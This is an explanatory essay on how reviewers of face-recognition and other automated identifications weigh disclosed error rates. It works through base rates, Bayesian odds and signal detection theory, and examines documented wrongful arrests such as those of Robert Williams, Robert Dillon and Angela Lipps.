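# How people who check AI identifications respond to disclosed error rates

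## What does a reviewer of an AI identification do, and what are they told about its errors?

In automated identification, such as face recognition, fingerprint search or military target recognition, software compares an image or a print with stored examples and suggests a likely match. Organisations that use such software for serious decisions usually require a person, the reviewer, to check the match and accept or reject it before anyone acts on it. Laboratories can measure how often the software makes mistakes. The question is whether reviewers who know this error rate give the match less weight.

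A detective investigating a theft in Detroit might send one blurred still from a shop's camera for a face search and get back a name, a driver's licence photograph and a warning. Under the city's September 2019 policy, quoted in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024), the result is only a lead to follow up and "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". An analyst's notes may come with the photograph. In one example, Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024), the analyst found that the eyes, nose, mouth and cheeks "appear to be consistent", while a hat hid the brow and hair hid the chin. The detective therefore knows that the lead may be wrong, but not whether such leads are wrong one time in a thousand or nine times in ten, and still has to decide how much work to do before asking a judge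 for a warrant.

### From a still image to a name

Face recognition software does two jobs. One-to-one verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does with a traveller's face and passport photo. One-to-many search, which the detective asked for, compares one image with a whole database to find out who the person might be.

The core operation is the same in both jobs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score, a measure of how alike the images are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. The threshold is not a fact about faces: as Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, points out, the system's owner sets it to carry out a policy. (Grother works at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs large public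 tests of these algorithms.)

*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses court records to reconstruct a police image search, after which Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The probe images, which show the unknown person, were three stills from surveillance video. The search went ahead even though an assessment rated their quality "poor". The software compared the probe with about 49 million images, including current and expired Michigan licence photos and arrest photos. Two algorithms from different companies each returned a candidate list of the 243 most similar images. Williams's expired licence photo was ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. His current licence photo was also in the database but appeared on neither list. An analyst then went through the candidates, chose the image that seemed the best match and passed it on as a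 lead.

A search like this therefore has two reviewers, an analyst and a detective. The analyst has 486 candidates to look through, but a detective who receives only the chosen photograph cannot see that the software ranked eight other images above it.

Investigative searches of this kind often have no score threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates however low their scores, even when the culprit is not in the database. Grother therefore puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in these searches at 100 percent and treats the errors that matter as those of the algorithm and human reviewer combined. Merino and colleagues note that guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, an organisation of police chiefs, call the human review "arguably the most important" step. That seems right, since only the reviewer can reject every candidate.

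Other searches send a reviewer only the candidates who score above a threshold. Some arrangements fall in between, such as one that Grother sketches and attributes to the company Clearview AI. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody, so the user lowers the threshold to 42 and two leads appear. Lowering the threshold raises the risk of a wrong lead, even though the software and the photographs are the same.

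### Why one system has many error rates

A false match occurs when the software matches images of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match at a given threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but increases false non-matches.

The detective needs another number, the predictive value, which is the share of the system's reported matches that are correct. It can be low even when the false match rate is tiny, because a search makes many comparisons and the right person may not be in the database.

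The effect of database size is simple to work out for most algorithms. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability FMR (the false match rate) and the database holds N people, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, and 10,000 visitors produce about five false alarms a day. How many of the day's alarms are correct depends on how many real cheats walk in. Put the same one-in-a-million rate against a database of 49 million images and the arithmetic gives something like 49 false matches for every search.

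NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* describes a significant minority of algorithms that do not carry out a search as N separate comparisons, including some whose false alarm rate stays constant as the database grows. Reviewers would need to know which kind of algorithm was running before they could do this calculation.

The rate also depends on whose face it is. Grother shows results for one 2023 algorithm at a single fixed threshold, with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. For Polish men aged 20 to 35 the measured rate was about 1 in 16,000. For Kenyan women of 20 and under it was about 1 in 200, and for Nigerian women over 65 about 1 in 72. These are comparisons between people of similar background, age and sex, which is where look-alikes turn up. Differences like this carry over into searches, where the make-up of the database matters as well. In another of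 his examples a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million, and no false matches occur across groups. A thousand searches from each group then give 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. The overall rate is a little over 10 percent, which is badly wrong for both. (Fingerprints are simpler in this respect: according to NIST, experts widely hold that their false match rates do not vary with demographic group.)

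Merino and colleagues note that strong blur or very low resolution can make a search return the wrong person more often, and that bad lighting can raise both kinds of error. The same defects also make reviewers less accurate. When the researchers showed 100 people pairs of faces in which one image had only 10 pixels between the pupils, accuracy was 50.7 percent, about the same as chance, while average confidence was 77 percent. An error rate measured on passport-style portraits is therefore a poor guide to errors on stills from a shop's ceiling camera.

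### Four things a reviewer may be told

Some reviewers get no information about errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces and deliberately withheld the algorithms' accuracy and decisions. Outside the laboratory, people who might question a match, such as a prosecutor reading the case file, may not know there was one. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each search result, according to a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

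A general warning, such as Detroit's policy, states that a match may be wrong but gives no number. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and a Louisiana agency's contract with Clearview AI required officers to do further research to verify an identity. Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who campaigns against police use of the technology, collected these warnings to argue that they do not work, citing wrongful arrests that followed them.

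A disclosed error rate is a stated figure for how often a system is wrong. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) told all 129 participants that a simulated face recognition system would be right on 92.3 percent of trials. That was its exact accuracy on the 78 pairs they were about to see. Because half of the pairs were true matches and the system's six errors were split evenly between matches and non-matches, it was also the predictive value (36 of the system's 39 "same" verdicts were correct). A police department would struggle to produce an equivalent figure, since for many of its searches nobody ever establishes the right answer.

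Finally, the reviewer may see a score for the case at hand. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after software returned a "93 percent similarity score", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so this did not mean a 93 percent chance that he was the man in the video. Grother ran four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two newer algorithms gave 6803.72 and 0.4118, both strong matches of a kind that different people produce less than once in two million comparisons. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match him, although its score of 0.562 was higher than 0.4118. Even on one scale, a score can mislead. Larger databases tend to produce higher scores because, as NIST explains, they contain more people who look alike. In tests of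 the algorithms of the time, NIST (2019) also found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

In the known cases, police reviewers have mostly received a warning or a score, while participants in experiments have mostly received an error rate. Findings about one kind of information do not necessarily apply to another. For example, people might ignore a boilerplate warning but still respond to a number.

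### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Reviewers' responses to a disclosed error rate are hard to measure because people's opinion of a machine and their use of it don't always match. Human factors research, the study of people working with machines, distinguishes the two as trust and reliance. The field studied pilots and control-room operators long before it studied face recognition. Trust is the reviewer's attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how often the reviewer's decision follows the system's output.

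A reviewer might check 100 proposed matches a day and accept 95. After her manager tells her that one in ten proposed matches is wrong, her rating of her trust in the system falls from six to four out of seven, but the next day she again accepts 95. She still relies on the system as much as before, perhaps because she has no time to look longer, has no other evidence to check, or cannot tell which matches to reject. A study that used only the trust questionnaire would miss this and report that disclosure works.

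Reliance on an AI system can also change when the disclosed accuracy stays the same. Hua and colleagues gave people the same accuracy figure throughout but showed the faces for two, five or ten seconds. After seeing the system's verdict, people changed their answer on 17.7 percent of trials at two seconds and 14.8 percent at ten. This is partly because hurried first answers are more often wrong, which leaves more to correct.

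Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking other evidence. Heavy reliance alone doesn't prove it. In that experiment, participants averaged 65.3 percent on their own and 78.9 percent with the system's help, but they would have scored 92.3 percent by copying it every time. The term fits better when people could have checked other evidence and didn't, as when a detective with a matched photograph never checks an alibi.

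### Ignoring the number, or not knowing where to apply it

Suppose a reviewer knows that a system errs one time in ten and still accepts a wrong match. An observer can't tell from her decision alone whether she ignored the error rate. She may have ignored it, and would have accepted the match just as readily if the rate were one in a thousand or one in three. Or she may have taken it seriously, doubted every match, examined this one closely, and still not noticed that it was wrong.

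Psychologists distinguish a reviewer's response bias, which is how ready they are to say "match", from their sensitivity, which is how well they tell true matches from false ones. Sensitivity is written d′, and a value of zero means the reviewer can't tell them apart at all. An error rate can reasonably change response bias by making the reviewer more cautious about every match. It seems unlikely to do much directly for sensitivity, because the same rate applies to every match and doesn't show which ones are false. At best, it might lead the reviewer to look longer.

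The volunteers of Edakoth and colleagues had no error rate to ignore, and they still let false matches through. They accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches that arise at lenient thresholds, where the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs. At strict thresholds, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21 percent, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter setting makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain involve people who really do look alike. (The researchers picked the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so these were hard cases by design.)

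The participants who knew the 92.3 percent figure had the same difficulty. How often they switched to the system's answer depended on how confident they were in their own, and hardly at all on whether the system was right. When their first answer was a guess, they switched on 30 percent of trials where the system was right and 33 percent where it was wrong. When they felt sure of their first answer, they switched on 6.7 percent of trials in both cases. The design made it hard for them to do better, because the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared and they couldn't look again. The study also can't show whether they used the figure at all, because everyone was told the same one. Testing that would require a second group that was told a different figure or none.

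## How much should a known error rate change the reviewer's decision?

Nobody can say that reviewers give an error rate too little weight without knowing how much it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, supplies the answer. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so that a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. For a proposed match the rule is

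odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when the two items share a source, divided by how often it turns up when they don't. At a ratio of 1, the evidence is equally common in both cases, so it doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart.

An example from guns shows why the odds beforehand matter. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, had 228 American firearm examiners make 1,811 comparisons of fired cartridge cases. The examiners declared an identification for 851 of the 911 pairs that came from one gun and for 5 of the 900 that came from two, which makes the likelihood ratio about 168. If half the pairs that reach a laboratory come from one gun, an identification is right more than 99 percent of the time. If only one pair in a hundred does, the same examiners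 with the same error rates are right 63 percent of the time. (Even "inconclusive" is evidence. The examiners said it far more often about pairs from different guns, so it ought to cut the odds of a match by a factor of five or six.)

### One search through a million faces

If a database holds 1,000,000 people and the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million, a search produces one false candidate on average. By NIST's formula, 63 percent of searches for someone who isn't in the database produce at least one false candidate. If the culprit is in the database with probability 0.5, and the software finds a culprit who is there with probability 0.95, the average search returns 0.475 right candidates and 1 wrong one, so about 32 percent of returned candidates are right (0.475 / 1.475).

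Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, the odds that a given person in the database is the culprit are about 1 to 2 million. A match multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.000001, or 950,000, which raises them to only 0.475 to 1. About two in three matches are therefore wrong, even though the software errs only once in a million comparisons.

A reviewer might say "same" to 67 percent of true pairs and 21 percent of false ones, as untrained volunteers did with the hardest pairs in the study by Edakoth and colleagues. Her "same" has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 / 0.21, or about 3.2, which raises the odds that a candidate is right from 0.475 to about 1.5. The share of accepted candidates who are right therefore improves to about 60 percent, but four in ten of the people she accepts are still innocent lookalikes, and she rejects a third of the true matches.

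These percentages depend on several assumptions, the least secure of which is the 0.5 chance that the person in the video was ever enrolled. An investigator cannot know in advance whether that person was, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. The two percentages fall to 9 and 23 if the chance is 0.1, and rise to 46 and 73 if it is 0.9.

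The calculation also assumes that the false match rate is the same for everyone and applies to the image being checked, and that the system returns only candidates who score above a threshold. Without a threshold, a list of 50 different people contains at least 49 wrong ones, whatever the false match rate. The 32 percent figure is an average over all candidates. A search that returns exactly one person is right 47.5 percent of the time, so the reviewer should also know how many candidates the search returned.

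The reviewer's own rates were measured on good portraits, with false pairs that scored a little below the one-in-a-million threshold. She would probably accept false pairs above it more often.

If the database grows to ten million people and the threshold stays the same, the search produces ten false candidates, and the share of candidates who are correct drops to 4.5 percent. A larger database is also more likely to contain the culprit, but even if he is certain to be in it, the share reaches only 9 percent. The owner can get back to one false candidate by tightening the threshold to one in ten million, but that candidate will be a closer lookalike because the software searched ten times as many strangers.

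Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how closely the best wrong match resembles the target as the database grows. They took police photographs of Black men and searched for the most similar photograph of somebody else in sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. The average similarity rose from 0.181 to 0.249 to 0.406, on a scale where identical templates score 1. They used only eight target faces, and the first increase could be chance, but similarity should be expected to rise when the best match is picked from a larger set. Earlier work they review found that the right person's score, unlike those of the wrong candidates, stays about the same as the database grows.

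A reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of a correct match when the false matches are closer lookalikes. Among Edakoth's volunteers, a "same" judgment multiplied the odds of a correct match by about 8 when the false matches came from lenient thresholds, and by 3.2 when they came from strict ones.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

A "93 percent" similarity score, like the one in the Dillon case, does not imply a 7 percent error rate. The score describes one pair of images, while an error rate is measured over many comparisons at a given threshold.

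To turn a score into a probability, someone has to find out how often two images of the same person get that score and how often images of two different people do, then multiply the ratio by the odds before the score was known. Suppose a score of 93 is a thousand times as common for images of the same person as for images of different people. In the million-person search, odds of 1 to 2 million become 1 to 2,000. Raising those odds much further would take other evidence against the man. Even certainty that he is the man in the video wouldn't settle his guilt, since the video may not show the crime.

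That ratio differs between algorithms, since each has its own scale, and between sharp and poor photographs. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold on sharp images, then blurred or shrank the images they searched with. In the worst case, fewer than 2 percent of enrolled people still passed the threshold.

### Caution and skill

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, gives formulas for the two ways in which reviewers differ. Let H be the share of true pairs that a reviewer accepts and F the share of false pairs. Sensitivity and response bias are

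d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards "different". For the reviewer with 67 and 21 percent, d′ is 1.24 and c is 0.18.

If the resemblance a reviewer perceives follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true pairs and one for false, there is a best value of c:

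c = ln(k × wrong candidates per right candidate) / d′

Here k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong match than to reject a right one. The disclosed error rate determines the number of wrong candidates per right one in this formula. It does not affect d′, the reviewer's own ability to tell right matches from wrong ones.

The table applies the formula to the million-person search, with d′ fixed at 1.24 and both mistakes equally bad (k = 1).

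| False match rate | Candidates who are right | True pairs she should accept | False pairs she then accepts | Her "same" multiplies the odds by | Accepted candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% | 3% | 0.1% | 32 | 60% |
| 1 in 1 million | 32% | 51% | 11% | 4.6 | 68% |
| 1 in 10 million | 83% | 97% | 74% | 1.3 | 86% |

A known error rate should change the reviewer's decision a great deal. A reviewer looking at the same faces should reject nearly every identification from the worst of these systems and accept nearly every one from the best. Reviewers who behave the same way whatever error rate they are told are making a large mistake.

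The table also shows how little the reviewer can gain by being cautious. With the worst system, she must discard 97 percent of the true matches for 60 percent of her acceptances to be correct. With the one-in-a-million system, she should also accept only 3 percent of true pairs if a wrongful acceptance is ten times as bad as a lost lead. If k is 1, a reviewer with twice her d′ could use that system to accept 83 percent of true pairs and 6 percent of false ones, and 86 percent of his acceptances would be correct. Better images or more skilled reviewers might produce that kind of gain.

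### What a shifted threshold does to a match

Small changes in a reviewer's own decision threshold can greatly weaken an identification as evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, the perceived similarity of prints from different fingers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while prints from the same finger average 3.52 and vary more. The examiners in the test declared an identification at about 2.97, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts the ratio to about 250. At a threshold of 2, examiners would identify 88 percent of same-finger pairs and 2.2 percent of different-finger pairs, and the ratio is 38.7. The ratio falls so quickly because false identifications are rare at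 the original threshold, so a slightly lower one multiplies them, while most same-finger pairs were already being identified.

Thompson then put his examiner into a toy legal system with one eyewitness, who picks out 80 percent of guilty suspects and 30 percent of innocent ones. Moving the examiner's identification threshold from 3 to 2, and the threshold for ruling a suspect out down by the same amount, raised convictions of the guilty from 62.4 to 74.4 percent. It raised convictions of the innocent from 1.6 to 6.3 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on who the suspects are. Counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the best identification threshold was 3.5 when 10 percent of suspects were guilty, 3 when half were, and 1.75 when 90 percent were. (He offers these numbers as illustrations, not as estimates for any real court.)

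Thompson mostly opposes letting examiners adjust their decisions to the odds. Examiners hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, who may slant it, and weighing the whole case isn't an examiner's job. Adjusting can also lead to double counting. If an examiner relaxes their standard because the suspect has confessed, a jury that hears both the confession and the identification will treat them as independent evidence.

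A disclosed error rate raises the same difficulty, because it bears on how likely the match was before the reviewer looked and is not evidence from the two faces themselves. The reviewer in the table who learns that the software has a false match rate of one in ten million is right to relax her threshold, but her "same" then multiplies the odds of a true match by only 1.3. A detective who trusts the match because the software is excellent and an analyst confirmed it is counting the software's accuracy twice, since the analyst's verdict already reflects it. It seems to follow that a reviewer whose verdict is final should adjust her caution to the rate, while an analyst who passes a verdict on should keep a steady threshold and report the rate alongside it.

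Examiners' consistency is hard to check, however. Thompson cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions about 10 percent of the time. He also warns that examiners may set a different threshold in casework than in a test, in which case the published error rate describes only their performance on the test.

### When to overrule a more accurate system

The rule for a single case follows from the same arithmetic. A reviewer should reject a reported match when

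k × (how many times likelier her evidence is if the people differ) > odds that the match is right.

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, 36 of the system's 39 "same" verdicts were correct, so the odds that a "same" was right were 12 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a participant should have overruled a "same" only on evidence more than 12 times as likely if the faces belonged to two people as if they belonged to one. A vague feeling that the noses differ isn't strong enough, but a permanent scar on only one of the faces might be. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold drops to 1.2, and the vague feeling is nearly enough.

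Knowing whether the software or the reviewer is generally more accurate isn't enough to decide whether to accept a match. The software in the million-person search is far better than any human at telling strangers apart, but most of its matches are still wrong. In that search, the reviewer should start by assuming a match is wrong and then consider what evidence would change her mind.

People can't attach a likelihood ratio to an impression, so a cruder rule that compares the reviewer's accuracy with the algorithm's may be more useful. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) had certainty ratings for 84 pairs of faces from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's rescaled scores. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen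 pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The algorithm scored 0.947. Averaging tended to help when the person's AUC was within 0.092 of that, so adding the ratings of someone at 0.855 could still improve on the algorithm. For most people further behind, averaging reduced accuracy, and it was better to accept the algorithm's decision. When the researchers included everyone regardless of accuracy, about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the algorithm alone.

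The best cut-off varies between tests. The researchers chose 0.092 because it worked best on those data, but in a second test, with 20 harder pairs and a different algorithm, the best cut-off was 0.188. The rule also requires an organisation to know how accurate each of its reviewers is. It applies to averaging the reviewer's judgment with the algorithm's, which allows a reviewer's doubt to shift a high-confidence result slightly. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the result can't make that small adjustment.

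Reviewers tend to make poor use of an algorithm's help. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of people aided by an algorithm to statistical models of how well two sources could be combined. Their performance was closest to the least efficient models.

All of this depends on the human and the machine making different mistakes. Averaging their judgments works because one is often right where the other is wrong, but it can't correct mistakes they share. For the same reason, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule has to come from testing the reviewer on pairs that the system has already matched. Suppose a reviewer accepts 67 percent of true pairs and 1 percent of randomly paired strangers. If the false matches in the worked search were random strangers, her "same" would multiply the odds by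 67 and raise the probability of a correct match from 32 percent to 97 percent. But the search returns the people in the database who look most like the culprit, and if she accepts 21 percent of those false matches, the probability rises only to 60 percent. If she accepted false matches as readily as true ones, her approval would not change the probability at all, however good she was with ordinary pairs.

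Face matchers can also make the same errors as each other, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Pangelinan and colleagues tested ten copies of a face matcher rather than human reviewers. The copies shared a design and training images and differed only in their random starting values. With good images and a database of about 13,000 people, any two copies put the same wrong person first in about 35 percent of searches for someone who wasn't in the database. If their errors were unrelated, this would almost never happen. Agreement between two copies therefore multiplies the odds that the person is in the database by less than 3. All ten copies agreed on a wrong person in about 6 percent of such searches, so agreement among all ten multiplies the odds by only about 17.

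Some of the system's errors are easier for a person to catch than others. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, argue that false matches at strict thresholds probably involve people who also look alike to humans. When software misses a true match, the cause is often something a reviewer can see and allow for, such as a mask, an injury or bad lighting. If they are right, a reviewer has better grounds for overruling the system when it fails to find a match than when it reports one, which is the result that leads to an arrest.

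## What did police do with the warnings they had in wrongful arrests?

In most of the well-documented wrongful arrests, police had a written warning that a face match might be wrong, and often they also had evidence against the particular match. Several of the people arrested have sued, and court papers from those suits show in some detail what police did next. Most of the suits are unfinished, so parts of the account are still one side's allegations.

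### A lead that was not probable cause

The Michigan State Police sent Detroit police a report with Robert Williams's photograph. The report stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest, which is the level of evidence American police need before they can arrest someone. Detroit's own policy contained much the same warning by the time officers arrested him in January 2020.

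The search results also gave grounds for doubt, since only one of the two algorithms had returned Williams. Jennifer Coulson, the state's analyst, chose him anyway. Her 2023 testimony, quoted in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), is all about resemblance: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips".

Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up, arrested Williams and held him for about thirty hours, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which was filed in a later case and also lists earlier ones. The organization represented Williams as well. The city settled his suit in 2024 for $300,000. A spokeswoman for Michigan State Police declined to discuss the error with the newspaper, but said the state relies on investigators to corroborate its leads.

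The settlement also set a rule for Detroit police, who had previously had only a warning. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law. Under Detroit's old policy, officers had to decide for themselves what would confirm a lead, and a line-up seemed to be enough.

St. Louis police also had a warning in the city's policy, which describes face recognition results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers to use them as the sole basis for any decision. In 2021 Detective Matthew Shute was investigating an assault on a security guard. He searched with a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, although the software's manual called for a high-quality image. The software returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, who had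 no apparent link to the scene. The only other evidence was an identification by the guard, who had a brain injury and had repeatedly told police that he remembered almost nothing. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

At that hearing, Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," he said. He was under cross-examination two and a half years after the arrest, so his answer isn't good evidence of what he thought in 2021. But if he already thought so then, he relied on a method he distrusted, and he would have learned nothing new from a more strongly worded warning.

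### "A 93% match on facial features"

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge of the case, circulated stills from the restaurant's video. On 15 December, a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office replied by email, and O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

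O'Connell's department had a written order that such results were "strictly investigative leads". Dillon's lawyers believe the email contained no such warning and left out the number of candidates and the other candidates' scores. If so, O'Connell had a general warning in his department's rules and an emailed score that seemed to contradict it. It would be natural to give more weight to the score, because it was about this man in particular.

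According to the complaint, O'Connell already had, or soon received, several reasons to doubt the match:

- The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer.
- Dillon, when O'Connell phoned him on the day of the email, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- Licence plate readers in the county had no record of either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

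By Dillon's recollection, O'Connell answered that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you".

These reasons differ a lot in strength. Plate readers miss some cars, and if they would have caught Dillon's half the time, the blank result only halves the odds that he drove there. The scar would help only if the stills were sharp enough to show one, and they seem to have been photographs of a computer screen. The manager's remark is much stronger, since a man who lives 300 miles away can hardly be a regular. O'Connell could dismiss it only by doubting her memory of the man. But his only other evidence against Dillon also relied on her memory, because she had picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up in January 2024.

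The case was then inactive for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for a warrant, quoting the 93 percent figure. Dillon's lawyers allege that the application left out the regular customer, the plate search, the phone call and the department's rule about leads. A judge reviewed the application and signed the warrant the next day. If the complaint is right, she saw the score without the warning. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

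Dillon sued in June 2026, and the agencies involved have each pointed elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said that it was "solely" for the State Attorney's Office to decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had sent the email, said that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's statewide system, told ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that results are "never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that liability lies solely with any officer who made an arrest on that basis. (The amended complaint, filed in July, no longer names Pinellas as a defendant.)

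### Matches that changed hands

A warning can get lost when a match passes from one person to another. In a Maryland bank fraud case, a bank's investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and sent back the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Nobody told them that software was involved, so they had no reason to consider whether it was wrong. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail, according to Yu and Wessler, whose organisation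 represents her.

Police can also overlook a low confidence score. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives searched with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 of crack cocaine. According to Dillon's complaint, the software gave a low confidence score to its match with Willie Lynch, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photo and criminal history and described him as the likely perpetrator. Lynch has always said the match was false.

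In Angela Lipps's case, the police misunderstood what the software had compared. In spring 2025, a woman with a fake military ID withdrew thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran a photograph from a fake ID through their own software. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) quotes the West Fargo chief describing the result as a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". Fargo's detectives received her name and "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures as well as the ID photograph, according to their chief, Dave Zibolski, in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

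The photograph on a fake ID needn't show the person carrying it. The software may have been right that the face on the card looked like Lipps, and if so, its false match rate had no bearing on the mistake. The rate also had no bearing on the arrest of Jason Vernau, a Miami man who spent three days in jail in 2024. The software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque of his own.

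West Fargo's police charged nobody in their own case because they didn't have enough evidence. Lipps alleges that Fargo had no policy or training on face recognition at the time. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she also alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, did not tell the court that the match came from the fake ID or that such results are only leads. She says he knew that she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on video. She cites differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

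News reports usually say Lipps spent six months in jail, but the dates add up to a little over five. US Marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), she left jail on 23 December, after 162 days. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* says the charges were dismissed that day and she was released the next, after 163 days, which matches her own account. She spent 108 of those days in Tennessee.

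The match was not the only reason she was held that long. According to the complaint, the Tennessee county kept her in custody while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police say they learned only on 5 December that she was in North Dakota, five weeks after the jail there booked her. Later that month, her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

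In March 2026, Zibolski defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had found probable cause. He also acknowledged "a few" errors that month but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

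Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy adopted on 25 March, defines a result as "an investigative lead only and not a positive identification", which is nearly word for word the warning that Detroit's officers had in 2020. The policy also adds stricter requirements. Officers may no longer use another police department's software. They must record how many leads a search produced and what else they did to identify the person, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. Training must cover automation bias and the technology's limitations, but the policy does not require anyone to give officers an error rate.

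### An officer's own eyes

Under British police guidance, officers should treat a face match as intelligence, not fact. National police software matched Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, to a burglar filmed in Milton Keynes. He says he had never visited the city, which is 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police arrested him on 8 January 2026, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, a note from Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers acting for him. The force says its officers did more than accept the match before they arrested him.

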